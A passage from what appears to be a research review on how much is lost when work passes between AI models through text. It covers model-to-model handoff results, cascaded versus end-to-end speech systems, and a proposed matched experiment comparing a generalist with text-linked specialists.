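$R$ is the success rate after the handoff, and the other two rates are for each model working alone on the same tasks. A score of 0 means $R$ equals the weaker model's rate, and 100 means it equals the stronger model's.

| What the new model saw of the earlier conversation | Opus takes over from Haiku | Sol takes over from Luna | Haiku takes over from Opus | Luna takes over from Sol |
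|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 47 | 36 | 50 | 79 |
| A summary by the previous model | 60 | 40 | 56 | 72 |
| A summary by the new model | 49 | 40 | 42 | 75 |
| None of it | 64 | 84 | 28 | 53 |

Sol solved 83.7% of the tasks when it worked alone, 79.7% when it received only Luna's edited files, and 67.5% when it also saw the full conversation. The extra text can't have removed any information, and a perfect reader would have ignored whatever was useless, so Sol must have used the text badly, perhaps by repeating Luna's mistakes. In the gain-and-tax formula for debate messages, this would be a large tax.

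For Claude, the handoff also cost more than either alternative. Runs in which Opus took over from Haiku with the full conversation cost $1.61 on average, compared with $0.72 for Opus alone and $0.90 when Opus started over after Haiku's attempt was discarded.

The earlier conversation helped the weaker model when it took over. Without that conversation, Haiku's score fell from 50 to 28 and Luna's from 79 to 53. This resembles a planner-executor pair, in which a strong model works out an approach and a cheaper one carries it out. A summary by the stronger model helped about as much as the full conversation, so a fairly short text could pass on much of the useful guidance. Neither weaker model reached the stronger one's success rate, but the shortfall may come from their own limited abilities.

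The harm to stronger models doesn't extend to every task. After a handoff with the full conversation, the stronger Claude model recovered 86% of the difference when users revealed their requirements over several turns, and the stronger GPT model recovered 96% in web research. Ganz and colleagues attribute this to when the necessary information arrives. A record of search results may be more useful to the next model than a record of failed repair attempts.

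*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* distinguishes this cost from its own handoff loss, which arises when one copy of a model summarises its work for another. Ganz and colleagues didn't test handing the work to a copy of the same model, so their results can't separate the effect of changing models from the effect of continuing from a different record. They also ran each task only once per condition. In both pairs, one model was stronger overall, so neither had to supply an ability that the other lacked.

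### Unequal training

Differences in training make the speech comparisons hard to interpret. A cascade can combine a recogniser trained on a large collection of transcribed speech with a language model trained on far more text. An end-to-end translator also needs speech paired with translations, which is scarce. *End-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition and Speech Translation* (2025) lists the shortage of paired data as a limitation, especially for languages with few resources. This shortage would weaken end-to-end systems, so the comparisons would understate how much is lost by passing text between models.

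However, *Ti-Audio* (2026) describes an end-to-end model that translated Tibetan speech better than the cascades it was compared with, even though little data exists for Tibetan.

Other differences favour end-to-end systems. Qwen3-Omni had additional training to connect speech with its language model, while Papi and colleagues assembled the competing cascades from finished parts. Its small lead may come from that training rather than from information lost in transcription. But adding speech can weaken a language model. Billa cites work by Cuervo and colleagues in which speech models did worse with spoken input than their original language models did with the same words in writing.

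Using the same language model in the cascade and the speech model removes one important difference between them. When Billa replaced a mismatched language model in the cascade with the one inside Ultravox, the two systems' agreement on common-sense questions rose from 0.65 to 0.78. Without that replacement, the extra disagreement would have looked like an effect of processing the audio directly. Matching the language models doesn't equalise the rest of the training, and neither Billa nor Papi and colleagues gave the systems equal compute when they ran them.

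### A matched experiment

No study in this section matches training data, training compute and inference compute all at once. An experiment could do so by training one general model and two specialists from the same starting point.

Suppose every model has $N$ weights. Let $D_0$ be the number of tokens of general text that both specialists need in order to read and write English, $D_1$ the number of tokens of German, and $D_2$ the number of tokens of chemistry. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token. The generalist learns from everything, so its training takes

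$$6N(D_0 + D_1 + D_2)$$

operations. For the specialists, the researchers would train one base model on the general text, copy it, and continue one copy on German and the other on chemistry. The total is the same:

$$6ND_0 + 6ND_1 + 6ND_2.$$

The two specialists together store twice as many weights as the single model, but processing each token takes about the same compute in either design. An equal limit on all tokens, input and output, would therefore roughly equalise the compute used when the systems run. Halving the size of each specialist would equalise storage, but it would also halve the training compute unless the specialists were trained on their data more than once.

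The test would need chemistry questions in German, which require both specialists, as well as questions that need only one ability. The researchers would have to check that each specialist fails at the other's subject. If $G$ is the generalist's accuracy and $T$ is the accuracy of the specialists joined by text, an estimate of the cost of the boundary is

$$(G_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{both}}) - (G_{\text{one}} - T_{\text{one}}).$$

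The second bracket corrects for any benefit of specialised training. If the generalist scored 80% on questions that need one ability and the right specialist scored 84%, specialisation would add 4 points. If the generalist then scored 70% on the combined questions and the pair scored 66%, the estimated loss would be 4 + 4 = 8 points. The correction assumes that specialisation helps equally on both kinds of question.

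A third system would connect the same specialists through a latent channel. Researchers would have to train the text pair to communicate too, with the same examples and compute, because otherwise the latent channel would have the advantage that Draft-KV had. They should also send messages about the wrong question, to check that the receiver uses the messages' content. A fourth system, with two copies of the generalist separated by the same text boundary, would show the loss from dividing only the work. If the specialists lost more than the copies, results from copies would understate the loss from dividing capabilities.

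If the latent channel closed most of the gap between the text pair and the generalist, text would be the main cause of the loss. If it didn't, the cause might be the separation of abilities between models. A translation model that lacks knowledge of chemistry may never identify the compound that "Natron" refers to, and then its internal state wouldn't contain the answer for the channel to transmit.
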